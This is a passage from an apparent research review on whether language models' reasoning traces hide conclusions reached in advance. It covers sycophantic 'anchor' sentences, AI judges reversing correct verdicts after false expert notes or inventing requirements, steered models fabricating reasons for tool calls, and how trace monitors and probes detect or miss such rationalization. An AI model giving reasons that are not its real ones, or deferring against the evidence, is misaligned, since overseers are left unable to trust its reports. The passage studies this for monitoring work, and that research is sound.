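H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. If a model puts 95% on one of two options, H is about 0.29.

They then split the process into two stages:

P(answer, reasoning | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

A model's initial belief could affect what it writes in its reasoning or how it uses that reasoning to choose an answer. Mistral-7B showed signs of both on a set of commonsense questions. When the model started out confident, its reasoning was shorter, said more about the answer it supported, and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. It also reached the initial answer more often. The quality of the reasoning mattered less to the final choice than it did when the model started out unsure.

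In a further test, models read another model's reasoning for an answer they had not initially favoured. On the commonsense questions, Mistral-7B adopted that answer 83% of the time when its initial belief was weak and 51% when it was strong.

Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a sensible judge would show much the same pattern. Someone who is nearly certain for good reason needs less argument and should resist a bad one. The last test counted how often the model followed the reasoning, whether or not it should have. A short trace that ignores the alternatives therefore suggests that the model already favoured an answer, but doesn't show that it was wrong to. Cases where the model started out confidently wrong are more worrying, because its reasoning seldom corrected the error.

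Some of the problem may come from models recalling only the facts that support the answer they favour, since reasoning tended to help more when the prompt supplied the relevant facts. On questions that depend on background knowledge, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without the facts and by 7.4 points with them. The gain also roughly doubled for Llama3-8B but shrank for OLMo2-7B. Including the evidence about a news report in the prompt may likewise reduce this selective recall.

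### Party loyalty and personas

A strong initial belief fits the "cold" account of bias, which doesn't require a wish to reach a particular answer. There is less evidence that models have anything like such a wish without special training or instructions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies on ten models. The original studies nudged people towards party loyalty or accuracy, for example by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation or their opinion.

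The models' ratings didn't follow the human pattern. No model's average ratings correlated strongly with people's in any of the four studies, though GPT-4o mini came moderately close in one. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons. In the main tests, the models gave only numbers, so the results give little evidence of how they would have argued.

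The prompts also gave the models no party to support, which may be why the nudges failed. Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender, and Pate and colleagues describe the resulting bias as similar to motivated reasoning. A comparison of how a model treats two sources should therefore keep its assigned role the same, because the role itself can make the model's judgments uneven.

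### Sentences that tip the answer

Resampling can show which parts of an argument move a model towards an answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) introduced the sentence-level method that Duszenko used to study agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. For example, if 16 of 20 continuations from just before a sentence reach the correct answer, but only 5 of 20 from just after it do, the sentence has lowered the share of correct answers by 55 percentage points. Duszenko's cut-off was 50 points, so this sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor.

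In one conversation, a user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked which events are most common along the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion. In the next sentence, it conceded that earthquakes and volcanoes were "definitely related", but it didn't go back to them.

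Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 sort the anchors into six types:

| Type | Share | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| False rationalization | 41% | Gives plausible but incorrect reasoning |
| Deferred agreement | 22% | Sides with the user's suggestion |
| Confused capitulation | 18% | Expresses doubt but settles on the wrong answer |
| Misapplied framework | 7% | Applies a real scientific concept wrongly |
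| Helper role adoption | 6% | Puts supporting the user above being right |
| Forced fit reasoning | 6% | Admits that the answer fits poorly but keeps it |

These shares are rough because the classifier saw each sentence without the question, was told that the sentence had committed the model to a wrong answer, and had to choose one of the six types. One example of false rationalization says that bacteria are everywhere, from the deep ocean to hot springs, which is more or less true. The sentence may well have helped to justify a wrong answer, but its wording doesn't show that.

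Still, the table suggests that looking only for open deference would miss much of the problem. Models explicitly sided with the user's suggestion in only about a fifth of the anchors, and twice as many anchors looked like ordinary reasoning.

*Thought Anchors* also measures how much one sentence affects the chance of a later one. In the Alder Street trace, researchers could replace the claim that the agency "would have checked with the city" and see whether the remark about malfunctioning counters became less common. If it did, trust in the agency was producing doubt about the counter. This test won't always single out one sentence, because a cue can also act as a slight bias that builds up across the trace. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to investigate this possibility.

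### Conclusions that don't follow

A reader can sometimes tell from a single trace that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, then mentioned a "careful examination" and declared that there were no solutions for any n above 1. The answer was right, but one failed attempt couldn't prove it. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. It may have had the answer before it had an argument, or it may have guessed after the attempt failed.

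Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured how often a model argues for one answer in its trace and then gives another. They gave models two-option questions with added notes saying that experts or most people favoured the wrong answer, and classified 500 traces in which a model gave in. In some, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer followed the note, while in others the note had affected the reasoning too.

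| Question | Who favoured the wrong answer | Right reasoning, wrong answer | Note affected the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Experts | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Factual | Most people | 42.4% | 56.8% |
| Moral | Experts | 13.6% | 82.4% |
| Moral | Most people | 18.4% | 80.8% |

Expert notes resemble source cues more closely, and when models saw these notes, their reasoning and answer were mismatched in only about a quarter of the factual traces and a seventh of the moral ones. A check for contradictions would have missed the rest. Kim and Flanigan think the difference between factual and moral questions suggests that models lack a stable moral standard to reason from. But before seeing any note, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only about half the time, no better than guessing. If a model's moral reasoning rarely led to the benchmark's answer to begin with, there would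 be few traces in which the model could reach that answer and then abandon it.

The reasons can also change between the trace and the final answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared the types of argument that eight models used while reasoning about dilemmas with the types they used to justify their decisions. They matched in 58% to 80% of cases, depending on the dilemma. One type, which weighs up values, made up about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications, so unrelated choices would both be of that type about 0.72 × 0.67 = 48% of the time. The lower end of the range is not far above chance. A different argument can still be a good one, but a reader of the justification may be assessing reasons that don't appear in the trace.

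### The same work, with and without an expert's note

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) give the clearest examples of uneven scrutiny in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They had models judge whether another AI system had completed a task, and let them check by, for example, running code or querying a database. Each model judged the same work three times without a note and three times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note was false whenever the model had been right without it. Across all the tasks, these false notes overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

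Sometimes the judge deferred to the expert. In one run, it confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database, then marked the work as failed and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. This is source-first judgment but not rationalization, because the judge stated its real reason in the trace.

In another case, the work answered a research question and cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't link to it. Without the note, the judge considered the missing link borderline but accepted it, since the reference implied the address. With the note, it treated the missing link as a failure and also objected that a different link led to the simplified edition of Wikipedia. The work passed all three runs without the note and failed all three with it. The judge had the same facts each time, and a strict marker might well insist on a link, so only a comparison of the runs shows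 that the judge's strictness depended on the expert.

The note could also change how much the judge checked. One task was to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but the system had analysed 12 invented ones. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After reading that an expert considered the work complete, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. In another case, the judge could not find a fault and made up a requirement for the task.

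Brown and colleagues had three models compare each overturned verdict with the original run and vote on what had gone wrong. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated about as well as before and reached the same conclusion, then reversed its verdict to match the note. Opus 4.7 was one of the three voters, so some of the runs it assessed were its own. For both Claude models, runs with more steps were more likely to end in a wrong reversal, possibly because harder cases need more steps and are also easier to overturn.

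### Comparing scrutiny under two names

Unlike a byline, these notes stated a verdict. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) comes closer to changing only the stated source. Fourteen models chose between literary passages and briefly explained their choices. They chose AI-written passages about 26 percentage points more often when the passages were labelled as human-written than when they were labelled correctly. In 5,846 comparisons, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with the labels reversed. Some of the explanations gave opposite assessments of identical features, but 5,846 is the total number of comparisons, so it doesn't show how common this was.

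The same comparison works for a factual study. Suppose a study finds that a new bus lane on the Alder Street bridge cut journey times by 12%. It timed 400 trips before the change and 400 after, with no comparison route. The two traces below are invented, and their prompts differ only in the source they name.

> The university's team timed 400 trips before and 400 after, which is plenty for a single bridge. A comparison route would have helped, but a 12% drop is hard to explain away. The finding is probably right.

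> The bus operators' association gains from this result. It timed only 400 trips before and 400 after, and without a comparison route the drop could just be seasonal. The finding is probably wrong.

Neither trace looks unreasonable by itself. Side by side, they show which differences the source can justify:

| Feature of the study | University | Bus operators' association | Can the source justify the difference? |
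|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trips before and after | "Plenty" | "Only" | No, the sample is the same size |
| No comparison route | Minor | Serious | No, seasonal traffic affects both equally |
| Interest in the result | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Partly, since it bears on whether the data are honest |

The association's interest could justify more doubt about whether it reported the trips accurately. But it doesn't change the sample size of 400 trips, and it isn't enough to conclude that the finding is probably wrong.

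One pair of traces could differ by chance, so the test needs many traces under each name. If the model calls the missing comparison route a serious flaw in 4 of 20 traces for the university and 15 of 20 for the association, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Coders should decide what counts as "serious" in advance and read the traces with the names hidden.

The researchers should also reverse the finding, so that the bus lane lengthens journeys. If the model is still harder on the association, it is probably reacting to the name. If it is now more lenient with the association and criticises the university, it may favour the conclusion that bus lanes don't work. It could also be trusting the association's result more because it goes against the association's interest. Some extra trust is reasonable, but it wouldn't justify judging the sample size differently.

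## When the answer is settled inside the model

Comparing a model's traces when the same work is attributed to two different sources, as with the bus-lane study, can show that the model holds one source to a stricter standard. It leaves open whether the model criticised the study because it already had a verdict or reached the verdict through the criticism. To find out, researchers have to look for the verdict inside the model before the model writes it.

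Researchers can cut the trace off partway and force the model to answer immediately. They can also leave the trace intact and use a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations. Both methods estimate when an answer became available, and researchers can then use steering to test whether that answer affects what the model finally says.

### Cutting the trace short

To test the invented Alder Street trace that accepts the agency's report, researchers would ask the model for a verdict with none of the trace, then with its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. If the forced answer is "probably true" every time, the remark about malfunctioning counters didn't change the verdict. If the answer is "probably false" until that remark is included, the remark did change it, even though it may be a poor reason.

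Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this test under the name "early answering". They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences, and the researchers cut each one after every sentence. Their summary score, the "area over the curve", is roughly the average share of forced answers that differ from the answer after the full trace. At 0, cutting the trace never changes the answer. These are the results for five of the tests:

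| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| School science, harder set | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier set | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra and less than 10% of the time on school science. Answers changed least where the model already did well without a trace, so most of those early answers probably came from recall. On the logic questions, many answers changed but accuracy barely moved, which shows that a trace can affect answers without improving them.

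Lanham and colleagues don't treat a low score as proof that a trace is unfaithful, since a trace can accurately report an early judgment.

Current reasoning models write much longer traces. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five such models at every tenth of their length and forced an answer at each cut. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 31% to 42% of forced answers were right with no trace and 49% to 73% with the full trace, depending on the model.

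A longer prompt might change the answer regardless of its content, so Ballon and colleagues also replaced each trace with other text of the same length. Across two tests, the real traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random text changed it by −4 to +4 points, a trace for a different question changed it by −18 to +3, and the real trace with its words shuffled changed it by 0 to +11. Most of the gain therefore came from what the traces contained about the question.

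Interrupting the trace can also distort the forced answer. Qwen3-8B often wrote a formatting command for its final answer inside the trace. When the researchers then asked for a single letter, the leftover command made the model more likely to answer "A", and accuracy fell at the end of the trace.

A forced answer may also differ from the one the model would have given if it had kept reasoning. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace, using only cases where the weaker model's own forced answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the stronger models answered correctly 21% to 34% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 43% to 68% of the time when they could continue reasoning.

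### Comparing the text with the activations

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer, forced the model to answer, and asked a trace monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the model had committed to in the text so far, if any.

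Simple probes that read the activations at a single point did little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each part of the trace so far. They trained the probes on MMLU questions, and these also worked on GPQA Diamond without further training.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as though undecided but is already confident internally. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from before the first word of the trace.

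To measure this over many questions, they compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the trace went on:

performativity = |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|

The measure is the average difference between the rise in the monitor's accuracy and the rise in the probe's, calculated at intervals of 5% of the trace. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a whole trace and the monitor's from 40% to 92%, the rises are 0.10 and 0.52, so the measure is 0.42. A value near 0 means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became readable inside the model.

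| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU questions mostly require recall, while GPQA Diamond questions usually take several steps. DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer early on MMLU but over the course of its reasoning on GPQA Diamond. This difference is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B.

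The measure compares rates of improvement, so it misses a constant gap in accuracy. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor for the whole trace, the score would be 0 even though the text lagged far behind. The starting accuracies therefore matter too, and here they support the same conclusion. On MMLU the probe started far ahead of the monitor, while on GPQA Diamond both started near chance.

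"Performative" is also a harsh word for some of this behaviour. A model that recalls an answer and checks it before stating it would score as highly performative, and so would a careful person who did the same.

Model size also mattered. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Models with more knowledge will more often have their answer available at the start.

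Traces often contain apparent changes of mind, such as "wait, let me reconsider". In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Apparent changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that they reflect real uncertainty. But the rates differ only about twofold, so a "wait" in a single trace is weak evidence that the model was still undecided.

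### The jump to a stable answer

In Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the aim was to find the sentence that settles the answer. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability p that the model gave to its top answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest increase:

increase at sentence i = p(i) − p(i − 1)

If the probabilities after five sentences are 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.94, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where the increase is 0.52.

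Every trace has a largest increase, so the better evidence is how much larger it is than the others. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model's confidence usually went from low to high in a single sentence.

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 often reached it 13% to 23% of the way through the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B 43% to 68% of the way through. The text after the boundary contained plenty of hedging and re-checking, but the forced answer barely changed. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

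To test this, they altered some of the numbers in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, either before or after the boundary, and forced a new answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text matters more, but altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using what it wrote.

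A more basic problem with calling the later steps idle is that a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as an idle step would. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to plant a mistake before the boundary, let the model continue, and see whether it catches the mistake. In this experiment, the altered early text ended at the boundary, so the model had no chance to check anything.

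The choice of traces also limits what the boundary's position can show about prejudgment. To isolate cases where reasoning helps, Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter removed many of the cases where the answer came first. It may also help explain why difficulty mattered less in their study than in *Reasoning Theater*.

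Models sometimes gave an average probability of 0.69 before the boundary to an answer they later dropped. A confident forced answer halfway through a trace is therefore not always the model's final answer.

### Answers available before the first word

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looked for the answer in the model's activations immediately before the trace begins. Five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model, the researchers built an answer direction much as Kumar and Chopra built their source direction, but used the difference between activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no". The probe scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with this direction.

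They report the probe's performance as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 50 correct answers from each model on each task, they also replaced the trace with either an ellipsis or a similar trace that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

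| Task | AUC before the trace | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

In the anachronism results, the answer was almost perfectly readable before the trace, and the models seldom needed a trace to give it. Yet a misleading trace changed the answer more than half the time. A model can have an answer early and still change it, so a high AUC alone doesn't establish conclusion-first judgment.

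The two methods gave conflicting results on logical deduction. The probes performed weakly, which suggests that models worked out the answer in the trace, but removing the trace changed few answers. The removal test used only answers that were already correct, and some models were barely more accurate with a trace than without one, so neither result establishes when the answer formed.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between using an outside tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Their probes predicted the choice before the first word of the trace, with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three.

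The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the trace but recovered by the end. Their early predictions matched their final ones more than 80% of the time, so most choices were the same at the end as at the start, but a substantial minority may have changed.

Some of this early success may come from the prompts. When2Call includes requests with no tools available, and the empty list is enough to predict that the model won't call a tool. Researchers can see more clearly what a probe adds by comparing it with a classifier given only the text of the prompt.

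### Steering the answer

To test whether the models use this early information, the researchers in both studies added the direction v they had found to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards "yes" or towards using a tool, and a negative one pushes the other way.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steering the model along the answer direction often reversed correct answers. It always did so more often than adding an equally large random direction at right angles to the answer direction. That comparison matters because a large enough disturbance can make a model guess, and guessing alone changes about half of all yes-or-no answers.

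Esakkiraja and colleagues tried 100 new requests for each combination of model, test and direction. At the strongest setting, with the models reasoning before they chose, steering reversed these shares of choices:

| Model and test | Made the model drop a tool call | Made the model add a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
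| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices, so the effect was specific to the choice about tools. The original steering reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning turned off (18% to 29%) than with it on, so reasoning didn't protect the model.

In both studies, however, the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its trace and its answer, so steering may have acted partly on the final answer itself and not only on an early decision. Steering also acted on more text when the model reasoned at length, which may be why Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on. The studies show that the direction can affect the choice, but not that the model normally makes the choice before it writes.

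### How traces justify a steered answer

Steering gives researchers traces in which they know something other than the stated reasons influenced the answer. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it first noted that the request was about music, not volume, then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

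Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered responses with normal ones and choose one of six descriptions. The two judges agreed on the description of 161 responses in which steering had added a tool call. In 108 of them, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds, as with "Baby Shark".

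Traces looked different when steering had made the model drop a tool call. Of the 88 such responses on which the judges agreed, the model visibly wavered in 32, hedged at unusual length in 29, argued smoothly for the new choice in 23 and invented support in only 4. Inventing a missing detail is an easy way to justify a tool call, but a model can justify holding back just by raising more concerns. A monitor that checked only for made-up facts would therefore miss nearly all the dropped calls.

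The judges knew which response was the steered one, which could have made them readier to find fault with it. The reversed answers in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* have a similar limitation, since the model that classified them knew that each answer was wrong. Its labels separate two faults:

- In confabulation, the answer follows from the stated reasons, but at least one of them is false. One model called Lionel Messi a basketball player, which made a sentence about him shooting a free throw seem plausible.
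- In non-entailment, the reasons are true but don't support the answer. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

In a random sample of 200 of these traces, 47 showed only confabulation, 40 showed only non-entailment, and 108 showed both. The classifier labelled the other 5 as sound. More than half had both faults, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it. The traces with only confabulation are the better model for prejudgment in practice, because they read like ordinary arguments.

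Steering had almost no effect on the one reasoning model in that study, GPT-OSS-20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict its answer. Its answers may depend more on what it writes. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer two other reasoning models, so the difference may instead come from the task or the model.

### A decision that appears late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, that followed a group conversation and decided whether to stay silent or speak up, for example to correct a wrong fact. They found that the model's decision was barely readable until the end of its trace.

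The researchers took more precautions than usual with their probes. They trained a separate classifier on only the words of the conversation, to see how well the text alone could predict the decision. They compared only conversations of the same type, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the type. They chose which layer of the model to read without looking at the test results.

| Where the probe reads | AUC |
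|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only, no activations | 0.631 |
| Before the trace | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the trace | 0.976 |

Until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the model's activations gave little more information about its decision than the conversation did. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. Their probe predicted that version's decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, which shows that the method could detect an early decision when there was one.

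The jump at the end is harder to interpret because the model has written its reasons by then, and the probe may be detecting a conclusion that is already in the text. The result also comes from only 196 examples, most of them rebuilt as three-line conversations. In full conversations, the activations before the trace revealed somewhat more than the words alone, but much less than the activations at the end.

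Mendi and Bent also found that when cutting a trace changes a decision, the missing reasoning isn't necessarily the cause. Removing part of the trace changed many decisions, but replacing that part with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Without its reasoning, this model decides to speak almost every time, so disturbing the trace in any way pushes it towards speaking. When they allowed for this, the content of the reasoning still had a reliable but modest effect.

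A forced answer with no trace may therefore show how the model behaves when it can't reason, rather than its initial judgment. For a credibility verdict, researchers should check whether the model gives the same answer, "true" or "false", to every report when they cut it off. If it does, the forced answer doesn't depend on the report in the prompt.

### A leaning, a quick answer or a prejudgment

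An early answer may be only tentative. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports asking Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash, so the correct answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the answer just before Qwen3-8B gave it.

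The oracle's reading was "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, it was "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases. The readings seem to reflect a general pull towards walking, but they didn't predict which responses would recommend it. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just six driving responses and the oracle was sensitive to how Jo phrased the question.

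A model can also abandon an answer it strongly leans toward. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a short piece of Python code would print. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, an older version of the language. Then the model wrote in its trace that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers. In the arithmetic experiments in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models temporarily became less able to give the right answer after they started working. The paper concludes only that information about the answer was available early, not that the models had settled on it.

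The experiment that comes closest to studying how a model weighs evidence is a five-day training project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz. They gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model invented criminal cases, inserted the word "VERDICT:" after each sentence of its trace, and measured how much the model favoured "innocent" over "guilty".

One defendant had 47 grams of cocaine and said it was for his own use. When the trace mentioned the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, the model swung sharply towards "guilty". When it mentioned his explanation for the scale and the bags, the model swung back to about neutral. In some cases the favoured verdict changed partway through the trace, and large shifts could come in the last few sentences. In these cases the model kept responding to the evidence it restated, even though it would have given a verdict at any point.

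A stable early answer may also be correct for good reasons, since the model has already processed any evidence in the prompt. Probes and forced answers would show the answer settling equally early whether the model made a sound judgment from the traffic counts or relied on the agency's name.

Finally, the probe may be detecting something other than a verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* identifies the words that its answer directions made more likely. For anachronisms, these included general terms such as "impossible", which suggests that the probe had detected a concept related to the answer rather than the answer itself. Before the trace began, Mendi and Bent could detect what type of help a conversation needed but could hardly detect the decision. A probe for credibility verdicts might similarly detect that a source is a tabloid and predict "false" from that.

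### Tying an early answer to the source

None of these experiments changed a named source while tracking the answer through the trace, though it would be fairly simple to do both. Suppose two models investigate the Alder Street report, which comes from either the national agency or the obscure blog. Each model looks up the traffic counts after it has started reasoning, and the counts either contradict the report or support it just as strongly.

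Researchers make the model answer before the lookup, then record its final verdict. In the invented results below, the two models behave like the two judges in the earlier worked example. The numbers are each model's probability that the report is true.

| Source and traffic counts | Before the lookup, both models | Final verdict, model that gives the evidence full weight | Final verdict, source-first model |
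|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, counts contradict | 80% | 29% | 67% |
| Agency, counts support | 80% | 98% | 89% |
| Blog, counts contradict | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Blog, counts support | 20% | 71% | 33% |

Before the lookup, the models are identical, and changing the source moves both by 60 points, so an early forced answer would make either one look prejudiced. By the end, changing the source moves the first model by only about 26 points but the source-first model by about 56. Reversing the counts moves them by 69 and 22 points, respectively. An early effect of the source that persists after strong evidence arrives identifies source-first judgment.

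When the evidence is in the prompt from the start, as it often is, researchers should also reverse it before the first cut. If the reversal changes the answer the model is forced to give with no trace, that early answer already takes the evidence into account.

They could also separate the name's direct effect on the verdict from its effect on the reasoning, much as Linzmayer and Elhadad did when they moved traces to a prompt without the planted sentence. They would take a trace written under the agency's name, remove any mention of the agency, and place it below a prompt that names the blog. If the model still answers "probably true", the agency's name is influencing the verdict through the text of the trace. If it switches to "probably false", the name in the prompt is still affecting the verdict directly.

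A probe's training examples should also pair each source equally often with each verdict. If most reports from the agency ended in "true", the probe could score well by recognising the agency. Researchers could then use steering to test for a cause, by removing a source direction like the one that Kumar and Chopra found and checking whether the early answer and the final verdict both change. If only the early answer changes, the source's name created a first impression that the model later dropped.

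## How well monitors that read traces detect prejudgment

Probes need access to a model's activations, which most people who rely on its verdicts don't have. Many of them can still read its traces, and if they had thousands of verdicts to check, they would have a second model read the traces for them. This second model is called a trace monitor, and it is used here to flag verdicts that a source or a hint decided.

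### What the monitor reads and how researchers score it

Monitors differ in how much information they receive. The one in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) receives only the trace and has to detect whether a cue such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" influenced the model. Others also receive the prompt, the final answer or a description of the cue. Someone checking real verdicts won't always know which cue to describe, so their monitor may perform worse than one tested with that description.

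The choice of question for the monitor also matters. "Is this reasoning biased?" has no agreed answer, whereas swapping the source can show whether the verdict would have been different if the report had come from an obscure blog.

Monitors usually return a yes or no, a score from 0 to 1, or both. Researchers can summarize the scores with the AUC, as they do for probes. They pair each source-driven trace with each trace that isn't source-driven, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the source-driven trace scores higher. If three source-driven traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two others score 0.5 and 0.2, the source-driven trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

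The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but anyone who acts on the flags has to choose one. The hit rate is then the share of source-driven verdicts that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other verdicts that it flags. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) combines them in one number, the G-mean:

G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

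A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing.

All these measures need ground truth about which verdicts the source influenced. Suppose a model answers "true" in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt names the agency and in 50 of 100 when it doesn't. The name influenced at least 30 of the 80 "true" verdicts, or 37.5%, but nobody can tell which ones. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) makes claims only about sets of traces, not individual ones.

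They also warn that such tests rarely yield reliable negatives. The agency's name may have influenced some of the other 50 verdicts too, even though the model could have reached "true" without it. A flag on one of those traces would count as a false alarm but might be correct. Hit rates are therefore usually more trustworthy than false-alarm rates.

### Following a hint or agreeing with it

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin compared a trace monitor with probes on the same cases. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four tests, once without a hint and once with a hint for each option. One kind of hint said that an expert had indicated the answer. Another put the answer in the model's own mouth, as an earlier reply, and the third placed it in a metadata tag. The researchers labelled each hinted response by comparing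 it with the answer to the plain question:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Option hinted | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B | B |
| Resistant | A | B | A |
| Aligned | B | B | B |

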